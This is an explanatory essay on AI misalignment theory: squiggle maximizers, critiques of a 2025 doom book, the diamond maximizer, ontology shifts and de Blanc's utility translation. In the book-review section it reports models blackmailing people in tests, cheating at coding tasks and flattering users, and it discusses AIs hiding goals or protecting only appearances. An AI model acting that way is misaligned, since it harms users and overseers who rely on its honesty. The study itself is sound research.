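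By the end, the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Whether an AI will have a bad goal depends on which goals networks tend to learn, and that is a question for experiments like Brown and Young's. The number of goals that fit the training data is not evidence that it will. Someone who predicts squiggles must show that networks tend to learn some goals whose best outcome is worthless, and that ordinary corrections, such as a few more varied examples, won't remove them.

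### The 2025 book and its reviewers

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's central claim as a prediction that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The book's own thesis, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is the blunter claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

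If Anyone Builds It uses titanium cubes to show that a mind could want as many of them as possible, not to predict that one will. It adds that this possibility has nothing to do with how easy such a mind would be to create. On that question it refers readers to the book's fourth chapter, which it summarizes as claiming that training makes only "complex, weird, and unintended" preferences especially easy to instil. A wish for as many cubes as possible is weird and unintended, but hardly complex. A complex goal could still be best satisfied by something simple, though the supplement doesn't argue here that it would be.

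Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence for alien preferences. The three reviewers run the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. They review six cases that the book's online appendix presents as signs of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding tasks, ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They answer that Hitler was a person and that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so these cases are not evidence of alien drives.

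They are right that none of these cases points toward squiggles. The static images that language models ranked above a cure for cancer are much stranger than anything on the list. When Yudkowsky and Soares mention that models behave oddly on exotic inputs, the reviewers reply that a superintelligence would have no reason to be in an environment that picks its inputs adversarially, and this argument would apply to the images too. It is reasonable for an AI that only reacts to what people show it. But a squiggle maximizer would pick its inputs itself, since it searches for whatever scores highest by its own standard.

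The reviewers also compare training to upbringing. A child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it, so they think you do get what you train for. But the coin agent and the key agent were trained by direct adjustments to their weights, a fine control that the reviewers find reassuring, and they still learned the wrong thing. Such failures are evidence that training doesn't always produce the intended goal, but we can't infer much from them about how often a large model, trained on varied data by people watching for mistakes, would end up with a goal as far from the intended one as making squiggles.

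The critics' most serious charge is that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares write that many goals could make an AI act nice, and that most of them would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard. The reviewers respond that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. One reader answered that some dangers follow logically from what capable systems could do and won't appear in weaker ones. This is partly true of squiggles, because an AI that can't build molecular faces has no opportunity to choose them over people. But researchers can already ask models to choose between written descriptions of outcomes and check whether the preferences become stranger as models improve.

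Barnett and colleagues expect those checks to work because they think AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. They compare these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. The book describes a sharper break, after which any mistake is fatal. If there are many stages, there should be time for the AI's smaller choices to reveal a goal best met by squiggles. The extra stages help less if the AI hides its goal, or if the goal matters only once the AI has new technology.

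### A prediction or an illustration?

Yudkowsky's comments under Ngo's 2024 post show that his argument depends little on what the squiggles are like. He wrote that they could be large and complicated, like giant mechanical clocks, and that all that matters is that they have no value "even from a very cosmopolitan and embracing perspective". He still guessed that they would be small, because an AI would economise as people do when they buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars.

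The odds he gave Ngo, "maybe 1:3 against", are loose enough to fit almost any view. If they are off by a factor of ten, the probability could be anywhere from about 3% to 77%. If they are off by a factor of a hundred, which he also allowed for, the range is 0.3% to 97%. It would be unfair to hold him to a number he had just made up when Ngo asked, but it is too imprecise to count as a forecast.

Ngo used squiggles differently, calling them an unusually clean type of misalignment to make arguments about because they so clearly aren't valuable. He also said he would change his mind if they weren't a central example of what a misaligned superintelligence might want. Squiggles are therefore mainly an illustration, with a weak prediction that such goals are common enough to be worth illustrating.

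The squiggle example is clear partly because squiggles are worthless by definition. If a misaligned AI had very complicated goals, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, we would need a separate argument that the result had no value. A universe of elaborate alien clocks might contain some beauty, or minds that enjoyed building them. The more complex the goal, the less we can infer from the squiggle example about how bad achieving it would be.

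Squiggle maximizers are only one class of superintelligent AI with inner misalignment, though a reader of LessWrong's page about them asked whether the term was meant to cover every such system. An AI could come to value power, its own survival, or the approval of a single person without filling the universe with any small pattern. Yudkowsky himself guesses that there is a three in four chance of other goals.

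The AI also doesn't need only one goal. A commenter on Ngo's post remembered Yudkowsky saying that a superintelligence that wants to tile the universe with sixteen things wipes out humanity just as surely as one that wants a single thing. Ngo replied that his argument also allowed for many goals, and that he had only tried to explain why some of them would be about squiggles.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) noticed in *Being nicer than Clippy* that Yudkowsky's imagined AIs look a lot like total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare. Both want to fill the universe with one highly optimized pattern. He added that the worry about AI applies in principle to other kinds of goals, such as curing cancer or a mix of substitute goals that training produced by accident.

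Carlsmith also separates two fears that the squiggle example combines: that the AI will kill everyone, and that it will use the future for something worthless. In theory, a utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, yet by utilitarian standards the result would be very good. For the opposite case, he imagines law-abiding people who spend their own money on paperclips and stack them neatly in their backyards. Their goal is about as pointless as a squiggle maximizer's, but a liberal society would leave them alone.

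So a worthless goal doesn't by itself make an AI deadly. The AI must also give no weight to what people want, or too little to affect its plans. In a dialogue in the online supplement to the 2025 book, one bird argues that a rich alien civilisation could easily spare a little for things it barely cared about. Another bird replies that the aliens wouldn't care about those things at all. Yudkowsky expects the same of AIs, because he thinks human niceness depends on accidents of our evolution. If Barnett and colleagues are right that training on human data gives AIs recognisably human drives, an AI that wanted squiggles might also have some regard for people. Whether people survived would then depend on how much weight the AI gave to that regard.

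## What happens to a goal about atoms when atoms turn out not to be basic?

If an agent's utility function recognised carbon only as a basic kind of thing, the agent would stop recognising carbon when it learned that atoms have parts. It would then act only for the sake of diamonds or carbon rings in some very unlikely universe where atoms were basic after all. A more flexible agent could restate its goal in terms of protons and electrons, but it would face new questions, such as whether every isotope of carbon counts. An AI that learned its goal in training would probably avoid the first agent's failure but still face these questions.

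### The diamond maximizer

The best-studied goal of this kind is the diamond maximizer's. In April 2015, Yudkowsky posted the problem on Arbital of describing a program that would turn about as much of the universe into diamond as any agent physically could. The program may use unlimited computing power, and its goal is far simpler than human values. If nobody can still write such a program under these conditions, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

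Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties in writing a utility function for diamond. One is that the programmers may not know what carbon is made of. They can define a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, and a proton as a combination of quarks, but quarks might be made of something else.

The other difficulty is that programmers who know exactly what carbon is may still be unable to find it in the AI's model of the world. In LessWrong's version, the programmers show the AI graphite and diamond through a webcam and note which parts of its model become active. The AI then revises the model to save computing time, and the programmers no longer know which parts represent carbon.

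The problem of finding carbon is worst in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict what its sensors will report after each possible action. It gives more weight to shorter programs and to those that have predicted well, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Only the inputs and outputs of these programs have a known meaning. A program that perfectly predicts the webcam's output might contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in that model.

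In Arbital's extreme example, the best program simulates a whole universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation there and gets it to predict the webcam's next bit. To count real diamonds, a utility function would have to locate that civilisation and read its thoughts. Giving AIXI the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds wouldn't help either, because it could build a machine that took over the webcam and displayed them.

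### An agent that can believe only in atoms

AIXI-atomic is an imaginary variant of AIXI that can always find carbon in its model, because it considers only one kind of model. Its programmers know the physics of about 1910. Each of AIXI-atomic's hypotheses is a complete simulated universe of classical atoms, with up to $10^{100}$ particles in LessWrong's version. All the hypotheses represent a carbon atom the same way, as the label 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

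The agent starts with a probability for each atomic universe. A fixed rule specifies what webcam data it would receive in each one, so it can raise the probability of the universes that match the data it actually receives. For each possible action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain afterwards, over some finite period, and averages the amounts, weighted by probability. It takes the action with the highest average. If the world consisted of classical atoms, this agent would be a diamond maximizer.

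Suppose the webcam shows the agent an experiment that 1910 physics cannot explain, such as electrons passing through two slits and forming an interference pattern. People would like the agent to conclude that its physics was wrong, but every universe it can consider runs on that physics. It therefore has to find one of those universes in which the webcam would show the same pattern.

A universe made of classical atoms can still produce quantum observations, because the atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The agent therefore comes to believe that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating a quantum world and controlling what the webcam reports. A computer and one set of quantum laws take much less space to describe than a separate coincidence in the motion of ordinary atoms for every experiment. This explanation seems silly to people, but it is the simplest one the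 agent can consider.

The computer would probably have to use an approximation. The state of 333 quantum particles with two levels each can require $2^{333}$ numbers, which is more than $10^{100}$, so even a computer that used every particle in the largest allowed universe could not store them all at one number per particle. An approximation would be enough, since the computer only has to get the webcam's reports right.

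Under the agent's fixed rule, the webcam is made of classical atoms and lies outside the simulation. The agent concludes that it has been watching a simulation through the webcam all along. It treats the diamonds that people can see as states of the computer's memory. These contain no objects labelled 6, so making more of them adds nothing to the agent's utility. The agent wants more diamond in the atomic universe around the computer.

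Arbital leaves open what the agent would do about this. The agent might try to send messages to whoever runs the computer, or look for actions that made the computer behave unusually. Either project could use a great deal of matter from the world people live in, so people would not be safe just because the agent had lost interest in visible diamonds. An agent built the same way to make carbon rings instead of diamonds would behave similarly.

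### A one-in-a-million universe

LessWrong also describes an agent that can consider other kinds of physics, but whose utility function returns 0 for any universe in which it finds no basic carbon atoms. Suppose the evidence leads this agent to give a credence of 0.999999 to a quantum universe and 0.000001 to an atomic universe with a giant computer in it. Let $c$ be the constant utility of the quantum universe, and let $u(a)$ be the expected amount of diamond in the atomic universe if the agent takes action $a$. Then:

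$$EU(a) = 0.999999\,c + 0.000001\,u(a)$$

If the agent compares $a$ with another action $b$, and neither affects which universe it is in, the constant cancels out:

$$EU(a) - EU(b) = 0.000001\,\bigl(u(a) - u(b)\bigr)$$

Suppose action $a$ would turn the visible Moon into diamond but add nothing to the atomic universe. Action $b$ would leave the Moon alone and, if the atomic universe is real, add 500 units of diamond there on average. With $c = 0$, $a$ has an expected utility of 0 and $b$ has 0.0005, so the agent chooses $b$ despite being almost certain that $b$ will achieve nothing. Lowering the agent's credence in the atomic universe to one in a trillion would not change its choice, because the expected utility of $b$ would still be $5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is more than 0.

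So an agent that is indifferent to everything in quantum universes acts just like one that thinks they are impossible, if the two agree about the relative probabilities of the atomic universes. AIXI-atomic and the agent with the constant utility can therefore make the same choices despite holding very different beliefs.

The result depends on the utility being exactly constant in the quantum universe. If the agent recognised even a little of the carbon there, so that $a$ raised its utility by 0.001, the expected utility of $a$ would rise by 0.000999999, making $a$ the better action. An agent that recognised carbon imperfectly would therefore usually act on the world it believed in, unless the stakes in the atomic universe were more than about a million times higher. This could easily happen with a goal that has no upper limit, since LessWrong allows atomic universes of $10^{100}$ particles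 and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

The same reasoning applies to the orthogonality thesis. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, asked whether the thesis covers an AI that maximizes phlogiston, which doesn't exist, as well as one that maximizes paperclips. Yudkowsky saw no difference between the two and pointed to the agent that considers only classical atoms. On this view, a very capable AI could keep a goal about something that almost certainly doesn't exist and devote itself to the small chance that it does.

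Geraschenko suspected that a better understanding of the world might rule out some goals. He also wondered whether a paperclip maximizer would interpret "paperclip" more loosely once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The carbon-ring AI has a similar problem when it learns what is inside an atom.

### Which atoms are still carbon?

Utility rebinding means restating an old utility function in terms of a new ontology. A diamond maximizer with common sense would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons and that the bonds between them had always been shared electrons, and it could then go back to making diamonds. According to Arbital, nobody had a candidate formula for doing this in general, though de Blanc had proposed a translation method in 2011.

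Besides finding the carbon, any such formula has to specify which isotopes count. About 98.93% of natural carbon atoms are carbon-12, with six neutrons, and about 1.07% are carbon-13, with seven. (LessWrong mistakenly lists carbon-14, which has eight neutrons and is extremely rare, as the second most common.) An agent that thought atoms had no parts would have classed all of these as the same thing. Once it knows about neutrons, it could count every nucleus with six protons, or only carbon-12. Both rules agree with its old goal in every case it could describe before.

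The choice makes an enormous difference to existing carbon rings. If the isotopes are mixed at random, the chance that all 1,000 atoms in a ring are carbon-12 is

$$0.9893^{1000} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 47,000. Only about $10^{15}$ of the $5 \times 10^{19}$ rings in a gram of natural carbon would still count. Diamonds would lose much less. An atom inside a diamond would count as long as it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, and the chance of that is $0.9893^5$, or about 95%.

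Rings the agent has yet to make are much less affected, because it could sort the isotopes first. It would lose only the 1.07% of carbon atoms that are carbon-13, plus the energy needed for sorting. So the narrow definition would make little difference to an agent at the start of its work, although it would wipe out almost all the value of a stockpile made from unsorted carbon.

Carbon-14 raises the same question of definition but matters less in practice. Even in living things, it makes up only about one carbon atom in a trillion, so about one ring in a billion would contain it. Half of it decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, and each decay breaks the ring containing that atom. An agent that wants long-lasting rings would avoid carbon-14 even if it counted as carbon.

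People can decide which isotopes count as carbon without noticing that they have. Arbital's definition of the diamond maximizer's goal allows carbon atoms any number of neutrons. LessWrong suggests finding carbon in an AI's model by looking for things made of six electrons, six protons and six neutrons, which would miss carbon-13.

An agent also mustn't choose whichever definition gives it the most utility. If it did, it would prefer the broad definition of carbon to the narrow one, and might even count silicon as carbon. The results hoped for on Arbital include an analysis showing that an agent would treat the boundary of a category like "carbon" as a historical fact, which its later decisions could not change. But the agent's history does not settle whether carbon-13 counts as carbon if nothing in that history depended on the answer.

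Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. People were used to valuing whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Someone who knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain could not work out from that alone how much the animal matters. But anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would be deciding how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without meaning to.

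A diamond maximizer could ask its programmers whether diamond made of carbon-13 counts, but it might no longer be able to identify them. If it had defined programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, it would find none after learning that atoms aren't basic. A squiggle maximizer has less reason to ask, because nobody intended its goal and its makers know no better than anyone else whether carbon-13 should count.

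### Is the problem only with hand-written goals?

A commenter on Arbital's page argued that the whole difficulty comes from writing goals by hand in a fixed vocabulary. The archived comments don't name the commenter, who may have been Paul Christiano. Christiano wrote a milder comment under his own name on the diamond maximizer's page, doubting that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

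The critic instead proposes an indirect goal, which tells the AI how to learn what its makers mean. Such an AI would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, without needing a definition in terms of carbon atoms. If its theory of physics changed, it could repeat the process under the new theory. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically, along with its other beliefs.

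Six months and several discussions later, the critic still thought this was a serious concern, and reported that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. The critic blamed the simplicity of the diamond example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The critic said that everyone agreed this could not work for real human values, and that people at MIRI, when pressed, gave a subtler justification that nobody seemed to have published. But the critic accepted that it is hard to get an agent to care about things in the world at all.

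De Blanc's paper supports part of this. He points out that programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they understand the agent's ontology, and they may not understand one the agent learned from experience. Arbital also treats the problem as a reason not to write utility functions by hand, so the dispute is mainly about whether the diamond maximizer is a good way to study what remains of the problem.

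In a reply to *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, one writer objects more broadly to the choice of problem. The writer thinks it is probably extremely hard to get an agent that reflects on its values and settles on maximizing one familiar quantity, such as diamonds. The writer also thinks that assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to imagine an AI that searches every possible plan for the best one, a design that may be impossible to align.

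The critic's objection gives a reason to expect a goal that came out of training to survive new physics. A trained AI need not have a fixed list of possible universes, so it can accept quantum mechanics. Current language models are trained on text about protons and isotopes before they could have acquired any goal about carbon. Their concept of carbon also rests on many separate facts, such as that it burns to form carbon dioxide and usually forms four bonds. A discovery about what quarks are made of would not change those facts, which would still identify the same substance.

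People are an encouraging precedent, since nobody wrote their goals by hand either, and most people who learn chemistry still love their families. Some feel despair when they hear that reality is only atoms and empty space. Arbital attributes this to a failure to find what they value in the new description, because human feelings evolved to respond to faces and landscapes, not to a list of atoms.

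The objection is less useful for choosing between isotopes. In the critic's proposal, the designers choose how the AI learns and can add examples when a new case comes up. A squiggle maximizer got its goal by accident, in training that may be over. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so training might never have rewarded the AI for telling them apart. Its goal could include carbon-13 or leave it out, just as the agent in the maze could have learned "door" or "red".

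A learned goal would survive, which is not good news for people. An AI that could still identify carbon after learning nuclear physics would keep making rings, whereas one that lost track of carbon would behave strangely, which might at least show its makers that something was wrong.

Learned systems can still have the other difficulty, that nobody knows where their model represents a familiar thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI learns to predict what a camera will show, but people want to know whether the diamond is really there. They may think of the diamond's location as a single fact, while the AI's model records what is at every point in the room. A second network, called a reporter, has to translate between the two.

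People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. It might learn to translate the AI's knowledge, or it might learn to report what a person would believe after watching the video. The two methods give the same answers in training, but different answers when a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. Translation could also be harder to learn. It may become more complicated with each layer between the person's model of the world and the AI's, as when the person's model contains solid objects and the AI's contains quantum fields.

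The vault example is about what people can learn from the AI, which may have no trouble understanding its own model. But if the designers used the reporter's answers to train a goal of protecting the diamond, the AI could learn to protect only the appearance of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think their problem differs from utility rebinding mostly in framing.

### Models with several levels of description

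AIXI-atomic simulates every atom in the universe, but no real agent could. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, a real agent is part of its environment and has to use models that fit inside it. At one byte per atom, a record of a gram of carbon would take 50 billion terabytes.

A realistic diamond maximizer would instead need what Arbital calls a multi-level map, a model that describes the same things at several levels of detail. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. It would know that wings are made of atoms without tracking each atom.

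Such a map could be used to rebind a goal. An agent might first know diamond only as hard, sparkling stuff, and later connect that idea to carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. If its goal is attached to the higher-level idea, learning nuclear physics changes only its lower-level description of diamond. LessWrong suggests telling the agent to care about whatever the hard, sparkling stuff turns out to be at the lower level.

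A carbon ring is too small to have a familiar look or feel, so the level above nuclear physics would be chemistry. Carbon's two common isotopes are almost the same chemically, so an agent that attached its goal to carbon's chemical behaviour would probably count both. But it could also notice that carbon-13 tends to react slightly more slowly, and the map includes no threshold for how much difference is too much.

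LessWrong's suggestion was not a method, because when Arbital's page was written, nobody had proposed a formal way to reason about probabilities across several levels, even with unlimited computing power. Arbital suggested trying just two levels first, with the lower one only partly filled in. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu in Estonia, argues that researchers had been treating many problems as one. One of its broad classes of problem covers changes in the level of detail.

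Arbital expects these changes to cause trouble long before an AI discovers any new physics, because the AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. For instance, the carbon-ring AI might start with a list of individual rings and then switch to recording how many there are in each cubic millimetre. If its utility function read only the old list, that list would now be empty, and nothing the AI did would change its score. The AI might also group rings of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 atoms together for convenience, and its model would then no longer record each ring's exact size, which its goal depends on.

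Christiano and colleagues think a deep mismatch about physics is a useful illustration but not very likely to happen. If it did, they expect it would be among the easier mismatches to translate. They worry most about messy cases, where an AI's way of thinking is not simply more or less detailed than a person's and may not consist of anything people would recognise as concepts. In 2021 they could already find a lot in large language models that they did not understand.

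Arbital concedes that people are more likely to avoid this alignment problem in practice than some others. Programmers could read each change to an AI's model if the changes were slow enough, or if most of them didn't affect the important levels. But they can do this only for a goal they know about, so it wouldn't work for a squiggle maximizer whose makers believe it has a different goal.

Training can keep a learned goal matched to a changing model. When a network's internal features shift, a goal that no longer matches them can lead to worse behaviour and lower reward, so training tends to correct it, but only where the mismatch affects reward. Once training ends, an AI that wanted to keep its goal would have to check for mismatches itself. While it still had both the old model and the new one, it could run them on the same situations and compare the number of rings in each. That would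 expose an empty list or a merged category, but if the old model couldn't represent neutrons, the comparison couldn't settle whether carbon-13 counts.

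## Can an old goal be translated into new physics?

A goal translates well into a new theory if both the old and new theories tie it to the same observations. Otherwise, translation usually distorts the goal. De Blanc proposed a general method in 2011 and tried it on a world of four cells, where it worked for the one goal he tested. His published numbers give a less clear result for another goal in the same world. Researchers have since found conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over, but nobody has a procedure that works for every goal and every new physics.

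### Matching states by how they behave

De Blanc considers an agent whose utility function $U$ gives a number to each state in an old ontology, $O_0$. The agent then comes to believe that a new ontology, $O_1$, describes the world better. To judge a new state, it works out which old state the new one corresponds to and uses the old state's utility. A new state may resemble several old ones, so the correspondence is a map $\phi$ that gives probabilities. If $\phi(i \mid j)$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$, the translated utility function is:

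$$U_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi(i \mid j)$$

The difficulty is finding $\phi$. De Blanc wants a method that uses only the behavior of the states, not their names. His ontologies are models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to its next state, and the agent receives an observation. A table $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state given the previous one, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation given the next state.

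If the two models differed only in their labels, their states would match one to one. De Blanc reasons that two good models of the same reality should resemble it and therefore each other, so he looks for the map that comes closest to a perfect match. A perfect match can be reversed, so he also needs a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not exactly undo $\phi$.) He chooses both maps to minimize this total:

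$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over all the states. It measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if the stand-in rules out something that can happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each observation term, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows the paper's text.)

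The first term translates a state of the new model into the old ontology, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The term is smaller when this prediction is closer to the new model's own. The second term makes a similar comparison for observations. The other two terms swap the models, so that the new one simulates the old one.

Each half of the total detects mistakes that the other can miss. If the method used only the first half, it could leave an old state without a new counterpart, and a goal about that state would disappear. The second half alone would allow the method to match the old states to one part of the new world and match the rest of that world arbitrarily.

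De Blanc suggests that programmers could use the method before turning an agent on. They would state its goal in an ontology they understood, and the method would translate the goal into every other ontology the agent could consider. Unlike AIXI-atomic, such an agent would not have to keep believing in classical atoms.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

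To find the maps, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the total until no small change helps. Different starting points led to different maps, so he ran the search 10 times and kept the best result. Each row of this table gives the probabilities that one of the five new cells, counted from the left, corresponds to each of the four old ones:

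| New cell | Old first cell | Old second cell | Old third cell | Old fourth cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left-hand end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth (right-hand end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the agent's translated goal. The new right-hand end has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, so the agent should still go to the end. De Blanc thought this was the most natural answer. The only other answer he found at all plausible was to stop one step short of the end, because the corridor had turned out longer than expected.

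This is an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. De Blanc notes that a goal about the agent's own observations needs no translation, since changing the ontology doesn't change which observations are possible. He dislikes such goals because an agent might tamper with its sensors to satisfy them. But in this corridor, "see the right-hand end" and "be at the right-hand end" lead to the same behaviour.

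If the agent had instead wanted to be in the second cell, a goal de Blanc did not test, the column for the old second cell would give the translated goal. The new second cell would score 1, the new middle cell 0.503, and the others 0.

The middle cell gets about half because it shares only one of the old second cell's two distances from the ends. The old second cell was one step from the left-hand end and two steps from the right. In the longer corridor, the second cell is still one step from the left, but the middle cell is now two steps from the right. The middle cell is also two steps from the left, as the old third cell was, so the map divides it almost equally between the old second and third cells.

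The blur changes what the agent does. The agent has to move at every step, so in the old corridor it could be in the second cell at most every other step. Its average utility was then 0.5, whether it used the remaining steps to visit the first cell or the third. In the new corridor, alternating between the second cell and the middle one gives an average of about 0.75, while alternating between the second and the first still gives 0.5. The agent now has a reason to avoid the left-hand end that its original goal didn't give it.

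De Blanc points out that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends. The old inner cells come back as themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle cell does so only about 28% of the time.

For the carbon-ring AI, the method would probably count carbon-13 as carbon, because it behaves more like the old theory's carbon than like any other atom in that theory. But nobody would have chosen this method for a squiggle maximizer, so how the AI reinterpreted its goal would depend on the habits it had learned in training.

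### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he only wants to open the subject. The method works only for models with finitely many states, and both models must have the same actions and observations. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if states vary continuously. The method also needs far too much computation for large ontologies. A world described by 40 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{12}$ possible states, so a map between two such worlds has about $10^{24}$ entries.

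In the comments on LessWrong's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a post that links to the paper, one reader thought it was too early to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions were unsettled. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which distribution comes first. For example, using a coin that lands heads 75% of the time to approximate a fair coin gives a divergence of about 0.21 bits, but using the fair coin to approximate the biased one gives about 0.19 bits.

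A critic in 2013 raised a different problem. Suppose an agent thinks a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to reach the highest number it can. It then discovers 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, with ten inside each old one. If each new position gets the utility of the old one that contains it, positions 90 to 99 all score 9, and the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. A smoother rule gives position $x$ a utility of $(x - 4.5)/10$. The average within each old position still equals its old utility, but utility now rises with every new position, so the agent always has a reason to go further.

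Someone pointed out in reply that a map that gives probabilities can smooth out some of these steps. The critic proposed choosing, from all the utility functions with the right averages, the one that best satisfies preferences about utility functions themselves, such as a preference for smooth or simple ones. The critic accepted that designers would have to supply these preferences because mathematics alone would not.

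### Later attempts

A designer can avoid translating a goal by stating it without the old ontology's list of states. Hibbard did this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent learns a model, then searches it for something that fits a description, such as a person called John Smith whose health it should protect. This works with any model that contains a match, but the model may not contain one. To function properly, the agent therefore relies on the assumption that something in the world fits the description.

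Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, defines goals by their observable consequences in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. The agent doesn't have to see its reward as it acts, but some experiment must be able to estimate the reward without bias. Two states that no experiment could distinguish must have the same reward. Such a goal has a meaning in every ontology that predicts the results of experiments, so it stays defined when the agent adopts new physics.

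In the corridor, one such goal is to be where reaching the left-hand end takes one step left. Another is to be where reaching the right-hand end takes two steps right. Both describe the second cell in the four-cell corridor, but they describe different cells in the five-cell corridor. Kosoy's approach removes the blur only if the designer has already chosen between these goals. She leaves open how to turn a goal stated in a particular ontology into a goal of this kind.

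In *Extension & Universality* (2015), Sarah Constantin proposes that under a good translation, the best decision in the old ontology should remain the best in the new one. The second-cell goal roughly passes this test, since alternating between the second and third cells was already one of the two best plans. But the other plan, which was equally good before, is now worse. Constantin says the proposal still needs to be stated precisely.

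Economists study a related question about people who become aware of new possibilities. In *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) uses six axioms to derive rules for revising utilities after such a discovery. The utilities of outcomes that the discovery doesn't affect can change only by a rescaling, which leaves the agent's choices between gambles on those outcomes unchanged. But when a carbon-ring AI learns about isotopes, the discovery affects the rings themselves, so this rule doesn't determine their new utilities.

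The most useful later result gives exact conditions for a concept to survive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables of its own. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the old model's hidden variable, $\Lambda$, is certain to be a function of the new model's variables, whatever those turn out to be. They prove that $\Lambda$ has to meet two conditions:

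$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that once an agent knows $\Lambda$, neither part gives it any further information about the other. The second is that the agent can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. Temperature roughly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium, because two well-separated chunks have the same temperature and their molecules otherwise move more or less independently.

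If each part determines $\Lambda$ by itself, then $\Lambda$ is information the two parts share. The new model's variables must account for everything the parts share, so they must also determine $\Lambda$. Conversely, the new model could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its hidden variable. The guarantee has to hold for both choices, so each part must determine $\Lambda$ by itself.

The result also holds approximately. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the batches usually have the same majority. The second condition is off by about 0.058 bits, and by the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

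This helps with de Blanc's opening example, an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. The agent's new quantum ontology might contain no clearly defined atoms, but the agent could still recover the temperature if the new theory made the same predictions about the gas.

For carbon rings, the answer depends on which parts of the world the agent compares. The agent can't tell from a few neighbouring atoms whether their ring has 1,000 atoms or 999, so ring size fails the second condition for separate pieces of a ring. It does better for the same ring at two times, because the agent can count the atoms at either time, and the ring's earlier vibrations soon become almost useless for predicting its later ones.

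Requiring both models to make the same predictions is a serious limit, because agents usually adopt new physics after the old physics has predicted something wrongly. The models may disagree about other things, so the guarantee can still cover what the old theory predicted correctly, but not what it got wrong. It also shows only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it.

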